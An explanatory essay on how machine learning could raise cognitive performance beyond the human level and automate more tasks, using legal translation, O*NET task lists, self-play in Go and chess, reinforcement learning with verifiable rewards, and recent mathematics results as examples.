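# Machine Cognitive Performance Beyond the Human Level and the Range of Tasks It Could Automate

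## What counts as superhuman performance, and what counts as automating a task?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which systems acquire skills from data or trial and error rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such systems play chess better than any human. They also write software, answer questions and translate documents, with results that range from useless to excellent. One forecasting argument based on this record is that machine learning could raise cognitive performance well beyond the human level, and that each gain would make it possible to automate more tasks.

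Some of the dispute over such forecasts is about what words mean. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human-like breadth. One definition they collect requires the versatility of a well-educated adult. Another, from OpenAI, requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet either definition and fail the other. It is easier to be precise about a single task.

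### Tasks, jobs and automation

A task is a unit of work with an input, an output and a standard for accepting the output. Suppose a French manufacturer needs a supply contract translated from French into English, and an English court may later have to read the translation. The input is the French text and the output is the English one. The standard is that a lawyer who knows both legal systems finds the same obligations in both texts.

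Legal translation involves several tasks, each with its own standard. According to the careers publisher Vault, a translator usually reads the text, notes whatever is unclear, looks up terms in specialised dictionaries and glossaries, perhaps reads further on the subject, and then writes a draft. Someone then proofreads and revises it. Someone may also have to certify the translation for the court, which Legal Soft's *Legal Translator Job Description*, a vendor's job template, lists as a separate duty. Finally, in this example, a person or a company signs the translation and so becomes liable if a mistranslated clause costs the client money.

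A job consists of many tasks. O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators*, a profile in the US government's database of occupations, lists 17, including rewriting legal documents in another language, compiling terminology, proofreading, settling fees with clients, training other translators and guiding tourists. A machine that translates a contract automates one of the 17, or perhaps three if it also compiles and checks its own terminology.

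Describing a job as a bundle of tasks is a simplification. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, point out that research on job performance has long also covered "contextual performance", meaning conduct outside a worker's set tasks that an organisation still depends on. They expect AI to affect such conduct far less than it affects tasks, and suspect that task-based studies have overstated how much of a job AI can automate. They do not test this expectation, but it is a reason not to assume that a system able to do most of a job's tasks could do most of the job.

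A machine automates a task when it completes the task to the accepted standard with no human correction. If a person has to edit the result, the machine has assisted with the task, even if, for example, its draft saves a translator six hours of a ten-hour job.

The case is harder to classify when a lawyer reads the machine's English text from end to end and changes nothing. The machine has automated the drafting, since its draft met the standard without changes. But the lawyer has still spent a day checking it, which is a different task, and the client must pay for that work until someone trusts the machine enough to skip the reading. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo calls a related pattern "incomplete automation": a machine seems to take over a whole task, but people take on small new ones around it, as when restaurant customers enter their own orders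 on their phones.

### Four claims that sound like one

"AI can translate contracts" may mean that a machine is able to translate them, that it does so reliably, that it is cheaper than a human translator, or that firms use it. Ability is the weakest of these claims, because one translation that a lawyer accepted without changes is enough to establish it.

A machine can get almost every clause right and still fail most of the time at the task the client is paying for, which is the whole contract. Suppose that the contract has 100 clauses and that the machine has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole contract is right is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For 95% of such contracts to have no errors, the error rate has to fall to about one clause in 2,000. In the survey of people in the occupation behind its O*NET OnLine profile,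 92% of respondents called exactness extremely important in their work, and 51% called the consequences of an error extremely serious.

Cost depends more on reliability than on the price of running the machine. The same profile gives a median wage of $28.58 an hour in 2024, so a contract that takes ten hours to translate costs about $286. Suppose that a machine drafts it for $2 and a translator spends four hours correcting the draft. The total falls to about $116, but the machine has only assisted the translator, not automated the task. Without the corrections, the translation costs $2. But if one contract in a hundred then contains a $50,000 error that the translator would have avoided, the expected loss is $500 per contract, which makes the machine alone more expensive than the translator.

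Hernández-Orallo separates what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. He writes that it may one day be possible to automate most of a physician's tasks, but that ethical objections or social pressure may still prevent it. Conversely, translators can make good use of a machine they do not trust, as long as they correct its drafts.

Published measurements differ in which of these claims they test. Of the 19 core studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 15 are based on what AI can do and four on records of what people use it for. One well-known measure in the capability group, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), counts a task as "exposed" if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half. Drafting our contract could easily qualify even if a translator still had to correct every page. In the usage group, Handa and colleagues (2025) matched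 millions of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model, to lists of occupational tasks. A conversation about a task shows that somebody wanted help with it, but not that the machine finished it. Neither measure counts automated tasks, though readers can easily mistake either for such a count.

### Expert level, superhuman level, and three ways to exceed people

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best living person. Expert level, the level of a competent professional, lies within that range. Performance is superhuman only if it exceeds that of the best people on a stated task. Expert level is often enough for automation. For example, a French manufacturer that would never have hired the world's best legal translator can use a machine that matches a competent one.

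The best human performance on a task may be far below the best possible. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and that writing a program that plays far better than he does is not particularly difficult. The gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance the task allows is its headroom, which has turned out to be large in chess. The headroom in translating contracts is less clear. Once the English text creates exactly the same obligations as the French text, there may not be much left to improve except speed and price.

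Superhuman performance on one task is also poor evidence about performance on another. Computers reached a superhuman level in chess in the late 1990s, and Hernández-Orallo notes that Go took another 20 years and a completely different approach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superintelligence" requires much more than superhuman performance on a single task. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses it for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. The full definition, quoted in *Superintelligence* by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, adds "in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills".

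In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms that such an intellect could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It gains from additional members or better organisation, and is strongest on tasks that divide into parts.
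- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and need not be faster or better at the things they can.

The guide compares this to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom's standard is much higher than that suggests. As Leo and Pablo report in *Collective superintelligence*, a collective superintelligence must far outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains, and a thousand copies of a translation program would not come close. But speed, number of copies and quality of thought are also useful categories for much less capable machines.

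Suppose a machine drafts legal translations exactly as well as a competent human translator. A company that wants to buy a French manufacturer needs 400 of the manufacturer's contracts in English by Monday. At ten hours per contract, one translator would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If the machine needs a minute per contract, one copy finishes in under seven hours, and 400 copies finish in a minute. The machine has automated the drafting, because its drafts meet the accepted standard, which is that of a competent professional. It has also filled an order that no single translator could have taken on, without anyone's understanding of French contract law improving.

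Speed and copies can even add some reliability, because one copy can draft while others check. If each checker misses a given error one time in five, and the misses are independent, three checkers will all miss it less than one time in a hundred. But independence is doubtful, because copies of one model probably share blind spots, and an ambiguity that fools the first may fool all of them. In that case more copies add little, and better thinking or a person who knows the law would help more. Copies that divide up a single contract also have to agree on terminology before they start, because a term defined on page two may be used on page thirty.

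*Superintelligence 5* also reports Bostrom's view that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at from the start, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. This claim concerns very capable systems, and the contract example does not depend on it.

### Where lists of tasks come from

Estimating how much work machines could take over requires a list of tasks. Most researchers take theirs from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US Department of Labor database that describes over 900 occupations. Sixteen of the 19 studies in the review by Putka and colleagues used O*NET data in some way. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, the current release contains 18,838 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation.

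Most of what the database records about tasks comes from people who do the work. According to O*NET's filing on its survey methods, the programme samples workplaces and then employees within them. It aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation, and considers stopping once it is sure of getting 15. Where workers are hard to find, it recruits occupation experts, who must have at least a year in the occupation, five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and contact with the work in the past six months. From the ratings, O*NET classifies a task as "core" if its relevance reaches 67% and its mean importance rating reaches 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

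New tasks also come from the questionnaire, where respondents can write in any that are missing. Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*, describe how the programme reviews these suggestions, partly with language-processing software, and decides which to add. One example in O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* is creating field maps with geographic information systems, which ten workers wrote in.

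A task therefore gets onto the list because people who already do it report it, which leaves out tasks that no person can do. Hernández-Orallo argues more generally that job classifications do not carry over directly to AI, because they derive from human workers and reflect one economy at one time. The list also omits some of what people do now. For example, the 17 tasks in the translators' profile do not include certifying a translation or accepting liability for it. A machine that could do everything on the list would match the recorded work of people, but its score would not measure what else it could do.

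### The forecasting argument, step by step

The systems discussed here mostly learn in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, most of it made by people. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at tasks, a program or a person scores them, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored better. Developers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a common scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which system is better or whether systems are still improving.

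With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training can raise machine performance on cognitive tasks above that of the best people.
2. Many useful tasks have headroom, so there is something to gain above the human range.
3. Machines reach the accepted standard on some tasks much earlier than on others, and features of the tasks make the order at least partly predictable.
4. Gains in the early domains spread to others, whether because capabilities rise together, because training in one domain improves performance in another, or because machines take over AI research and speed up progress generally.
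5. As capability rises, machines can therefore complete more and more tasks without correction, including some that no person can do.
6. Few tasks stay out of reach because they need something other than better thinking, such as a body, legal standing or another person's trust.
7. If machine learning keeps advancing, then, most tasks come within reach of automation.

The conclusion is about ability and reliability. Whether machines would also be cheaper, and whether firms would use them, are further questions.

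People already perform every task in O*NET to a standard somebody accepts. Automating the entire list would therefore take reliable, expert-level work across a very wide range of tasks, but would not strictly require superhuman thought on any of them. Someone who doubts that machines will ever think better than the best people can still accept much of the conclusion. The conclusion depends more on gains in one domain spreading to others. If they don't spread, a machine could outdo every living mathematician while the French manufacturer still needed a human translator.

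## Why might machine learning take cognitive performance past the human level?

The first step of the forecasting argument is that training can raise machine performance on cognitive tasks above that of the best people. This assumes that physics allows better thinking than the human brain can manage, and that machine learning can surpass people even though much of its training material comes from them. The first assumption is fairly easy to support, and most of the serious disagreement is about the second.

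### The brain as a physical device

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that compares brains with computer hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as fast. A brain can therefore take only about a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it has to do a great deal in parallel.

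Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, and between electronic processors at up to the speed of light. At these speeds, if any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across and an electronic system about 1,500 kilometres. Skull size and food supply keep real brains much smaller than that. The brain needs only roughly 20 watts, but it cannot draw ten thousand times more power when a problem is hard, whereas a data centre can draw that much.

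Machine learning systems also differ from brains in being software. An engineer can change one part of a program, test it and undo the change, which is hard to do with living tissue. Software is also easy to copy. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, whereas a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Better algorithms can also improve performance more than faster hardware does. On one production-planning benchmark he cites, performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

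Adding hardware does not always speed up thought. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction *f* of a computation can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). When 95% of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it a little under 20 times faster, and the speedup always stays below 20 times however many more are added. Extra processors can still help by letting the machine consider more possibilities in the same time.

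All of this supports only the claim that better-than-human thought is possible. A neuron's firing rate and a processor's clock speed are measures of components, and Bostrom granted in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers. Sotala collects estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind, which range from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. The highest is for a detailed simulation of a brain. That range is too wide to establish what hardware would be enough.

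Evolution gives another reason to doubt that people are near the limit of cognitive performance. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people adapt well only within the range of tasks that mattered for survival. They report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk disagree, arguing that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. On either view, a machine with more time and memory could do better.

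### Can engineers extend the method?

Chalmers (2010) makes a more direct argument in *The Singularity*. He calls a method of building AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He argues that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, that its builders will soon be able to extend that method, and that the result will be more intelligent than any human. The second and third steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first.

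Chalmers thinks machine learning could produce intelligence beyond the human level, since engineers could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be improved in this way. Human reproduction is one such method, but he observes that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Making a brain simulation more exact does not lead past the human level either, because beyond some point the simulation only gets closer to the brain it copies.

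Machines might not surpass human intelligence if humans are already as intelligent as a system can be, if they occupy a local peak with no easy path upward, or if human engineers cannot build anything better than themselves. Chalmers finds these possibilities not very plausible in advance, though he does not rule them out. The local peak seems the hardest to dismiss, because a method can stop improving for reasons unrelated to the limits of intelligence.

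Chalmers was writing before language models, but pre-training has something in common with his example of brain simulation. If success means reproducing what people write, more success could simply mean reproducing it more closely. Engineers can extend pre-training, but whether it is extendible in Chalmers's sense depends on whether extending it does more than make the reproduction closer.

### What scaling laws predict

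Scaling laws describe how prediction improves as engineers extend pre-training. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *aC*<sup>−α</sup>

where *L* is the average prediction error on new text and *C* is the computation that training uses. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the error that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate *a* and α from experiments, and similar formulas relate error to the size of the model and the amount of data.

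If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the removable error by about 11%, and halving that error takes about a million times as much computation. The formula contains nothing that corresponds to the human level, which is one reason to expect that progress need not stop there. But the formula describes prediction error rather than the skills that customers pay for.

A system that predicts human choices more accurately can perform worse at the task itself, because accurate prediction includes predicting people's mistakes. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to play Go. One learned to predict the moves of human experts, and the other learned by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second was beating it within a day of training.

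Averaging prediction error over all words can also hide errors on the few that matter most. A contract may contain thousands of words, most of them easy to predict, but its meaning may depend on whether one clause uses "may" or "shall". Small gains in accuracy on each part of a task can also greatly improve the result as a whole. In the earlier example of a 100-clause contract, raising accuracy per clause from 99% to 99.9% raises the share of contracts with no errors from 37% to 90%. Prediction error can therefore fall smoothly while what a machine can complete without help changes suddenly.

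A machine trained to predict human text could become better than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text is sometimes harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and writes down the product, followed by the two factors. The writer only had to multiply, but a machine that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the rest, which is far harder. Perfect prediction would thus require superhuman ability at some tasks. It is less clear whether training would ever produce that ability, since such passages are rare and predicting them correctly barely lowers the average error.

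### Self-play

Through self-play, a program can learn without human examples. Earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself.

Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead along 1,600 lines of play, favouring moves that look promising and moves it has seldom tried. It then chooses among moves according to how often the search visited them. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the network to reduce

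(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the squared gap between the actual result *z* and the network's estimate *v*. The second gets smaller as the network's move probabilities **p** approach the search's probabilities **π**.

The method can keep improving because search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone. The network learns to imitate those moves, which are not based on how people play, and the next search then starts from a better network and finds still stronger moves to imitate.

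After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaGo Zero came to choose previously unknown corner sequences over known ones, so it was not just playing as humans do with fewer mistakes.

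In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi and Go. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40 at Go. The team used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate instance for each.

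These results show that a learner can pass the human level. But they come from games, where a computer can simulate every move exactly, the rules determine the winner, and playing another million games takes only computing time. Legal translation has no opponent, and its closest equivalent to a final score may be a court judgment years later.

### Training against an automatic check

Mathematics and programming have no opponent either, but a program can often check the result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses that check as the score. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran it in a typical form. One training step goes roughly like this:

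1. The system selects 128 problems with known answers.
2. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. They differ because it chooses words partly at random.
3. A checker gives a solution 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the solution has to pass a set of tests.
4. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline. One popular algorithm uses the average for the same problem. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so a right solution is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. (The usual version also rescales these numbers.)
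5. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the words of the above-average solutions slightly more probable and those of the others slightly less so. A cap keeps any single step from changing the probabilities too much.

The checker judges only the model's answer, not its method. The model can therefore learn a method that nobody showed it, which is how it might surpass the people it learned from. However, it first has to find a right answer by chance. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight. For a model that solves it once in a thousand, the chance is under 1%.

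### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also outperform each of its teachers by combining their judgments. Suppose eleven lawyers read an ambiguous clause, each with an independent 70% chance of reading it correctly. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong, so it is right about 92% of the time.

Much of this gain disappears if the lawyers make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that they all misread the same one clause in five, and that each reads the other clauses correctly 87.5% of the time. Each lawyer is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, and a thousand such lawyers would do no better. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each lawyer has only a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time.

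*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in chess. The researchers trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They never gave the models a board or the rules. They then rated each model through 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

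The first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data, but only when the researchers set the sampling temperature close to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and near zero the model nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. This works like a vote among the players in its training data. At the ordinary temperature, the model reproduces their mixture of good moves and blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, such a mixture can't beat the best player in it. The improvement came mostly from large gains in a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder.

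The third model did not pass 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out, and their measurements of move variety in common positions are consistent with this. If so, averaging helps least among the best experts, where it would matter most for superhuman performance. They also say that the experiment offers no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

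They also prove a result about specialists that may matter more for ordinary work. If each expert is good in one area and guesses elsewhere, a model trained on all of them can outperform each of them overall. For example, a translator who knows French construction law may know little about patents. A model trained on the work of both construction and patent translators could be more useful than either, even if it translated construction contracts no better than the construction specialist.

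### Searching for longer

The same trained model can perform at very different levels depending on how much computation it uses on a problem. Silver and colleagues rated the Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Without search, when it played the move its network rated most probable, it scored 3,055, almost 700 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. With five seconds of search per move, it scored 5,185. The network alone might well have lost to the best human players, but with search the program was far stronger than they were.

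Search works much better when good judgement guides it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. Yet Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, because its network focused the search on promising lines.

Language models can do something similar by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, or by making many attempts and choosing one, though choosing well is often difficult. A Go program can use its estimate of who is winning, and a programming model may have tests to run. A machine that drafts a clause of our French contract a hundred times also needs a way to tell which draft is right. Taking a vote among the drafts runs into the same problem of shared errors as with the eleven lawyers.

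### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only reliability?

The main objection to extending self-play's success to language models is that they start from human text and may never get far from it. Reinforcement learning would then only make a model better at producing what it had already learned in pre-training. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after training with verifiable rewards.

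The pass@*k* measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right, since a model that fails on its first try may still be able to solve the problem. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts on each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

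Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

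Lucky guesses could explain some of this in mathematics, where a wrong argument can end in the right number. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one benchmark, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. The base models also already gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

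Training could make a task worth automating even if it adds no ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is no use to a customer who cannot tell which attempt is right, but training that raises the rate to 90% could make the task worth handing over.

The result is more of a problem for the claim that training takes models past people, but there are reasons not to read it as a general limit. Whether a base model can already solve a problem depends partly on how many attempts it is allowed. AlphaGo Zero's network gave some probability to brilliant moves when it was still playing at random, but it could not yet play Go. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would contain the solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they answer that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This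 is a good answer for the problems they tested, but it leaves open whether training could move a model by stages towards solutions that it would at first almost never have produced, as happened in Go.

Longer training might do that. One of the programming models in the comparison had trained for 832 steps, while the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 700,000. The steps are not equivalent, but the gap is so large that results from short runs and long runs are a poor guide to each other. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model improved slightly at high *k* but still did worse than its base model. They leave open whether more training would reverse the result. They also suggest better exploration and tasks in which the model acts over several turns and sees the results of its actions.

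Another proposal is to change the order of the problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum generally gives the model problems that it can sometimes solve, then harder ones as it improves. This addresses the weakness in the training step, because a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts teaches it almost nothing, but may become useful after easier problems have raised the rate to one in ten.

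Yue and colleagues did find one method that expanded what a model could solve, which was to train a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The small model then solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested, so it could learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it. However, this method requires a stronger model to learn from, so it isn't available for the most capable model.

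Even if reinforcement learning could never take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, those abilities might still exceed human ones. Base models draw on more fields than any person can study, and they can make a thousand attempts at a problem. If one of those attempts contained a proof that no mathematician had found, reinforcement learning would only need to make the model produce such proofs often.

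## How far past people have machines gone, and what sets the limit?

Board games have the longest record of machines advancing through the human range and beyond it. The record in mathematics is shorter and harder to interpret, but it is closer to useful work. How much further machines could go depends on how much room for improvement each task leaves.

### Crossing the human range

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957 the first complete program apparently played like a human beginner, at around 800 on the Elo rating scale, though this figure is shaky because it comes from a book that gives no source for it. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, higher than any person's rating before or since. Winning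 one match does not show that a program is stronger overall, though people often date superhuman chess to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Machines took about 38 years to cross the human range in English draughts, from a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 to Chinook's title in 1994. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls the underlying data somewhat unreliable. The 1994 date is also generous for superhuman play, because Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness after they drew six games. In Go, the crossing took more than 30 years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts its end in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero surpassed that version later that year.

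Machines crossed the range of human performance much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the crossing time at three years. In the ImageNet test, a system gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five people who tried the test informally had a median error rate of 19%, and a neural network called AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. A person who had practised on the categories had an error rate of 5.1%, which a Microsoft system beat in 2015.

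Nobody spends years learning to label ImageNet photographs, so we don't know how well a gifted and dedicated person could do. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats a 5.1% error rate as average human performance and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when the best system made about half as many errors. By that measure, the crossing to superhuman level took four years. The same project estimates that programs needed 18 years to go from better than average to superhuman at limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

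Chess ratings show no sign that progress slowed when programs reached the level of the best human players. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957, when the rating was 800, and 2006, when Rybka was rated 2902. They gained about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3558. The comparison is rough because the 1957 rating is doubtful.

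### What a chess rating gap means

Elo ratings predict results. If a player rated *R* meets an opponent rated *S*, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*S* − *R*)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human player, had a rating of 2840 in May 2026, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). One list puts the program Stockfish at about 3650 in ordinary chess. The gap is 810 points, so the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.0094, or about one point in 107 games. Two draws and 105 losses would be a normal result.

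That figure is less precise than it looks. Elo ratings compare players who play one another, and top programs now play almost entirely against other programs. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, and 3829 on a list for another variant. With those ratings, the Elo formula would cut Carlsen's expected score to one point in about 1,360 games and one in about 300, respectively. Neither estimate is reliable, because his rating comes from a different game and a different pool of players.

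A direct test gives a cruder but more trustworthy comparison. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated human chess player, played four games against an earlier version of Stockfish. He had help from an older version of Rybka in two of them and began the other two a pawn ahead. He lost each pair of games by 1½ to ½, and the programs have become much stronger since.

People have also improved at chess. Bilalic and Vaci, in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of their play rose substantially after personal computers and internet access spread in the late 1990s, and again after deep neural networks for chess arrived. The best human performance therefore partly reflects what people have learned from machines, though in chess people remain far behind them.

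### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

There is no Elo scale for mathematicians, so most measurements of machines in mathematics come from tests. One of the hardest is FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI built from problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch launched the test's top level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. The best system at the time scored about 5%, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model of that name scored 97.6%.

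The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction cannot explain most of the rise unless Tier 4 had far more errors than the rest of FrontierMath. Even if flawed problems had lowered the 2025 system's score by 42 percentage points, its true score would have been under 50%. On the corrected set, OpenAI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73.2% and its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. Astra's score implies it missed only one problem. According to QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

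Few mathematicians, if any, could answer such questions across so many fields in the time a machine takes, so Astra may well be superhuman at this particular test. But the test uses only solved problems, so it can't show whether a system would find what the best mathematicians have failed to find. Evidence of that has to come from open problems.

For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to reduce it to 186, and that the model also improved a term in a bound on large gaps that had stood for over 80 years. If the proofs are correct, they go beyond anything people had published on these questions. OpenAI says only that Astra "helped" with the first result, so it is unclear how much of that work was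 the model's own.

A problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the list associated with mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it was a different task from proving the theorems.

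### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions include two of the more prominent claims, one about the Riemann zeta function and one about a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

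If each family answered one problem, the model produced something publishable on about 9% of the problems posed. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only what it judged significant enough, so 9% is not a success rate. An independent panel of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

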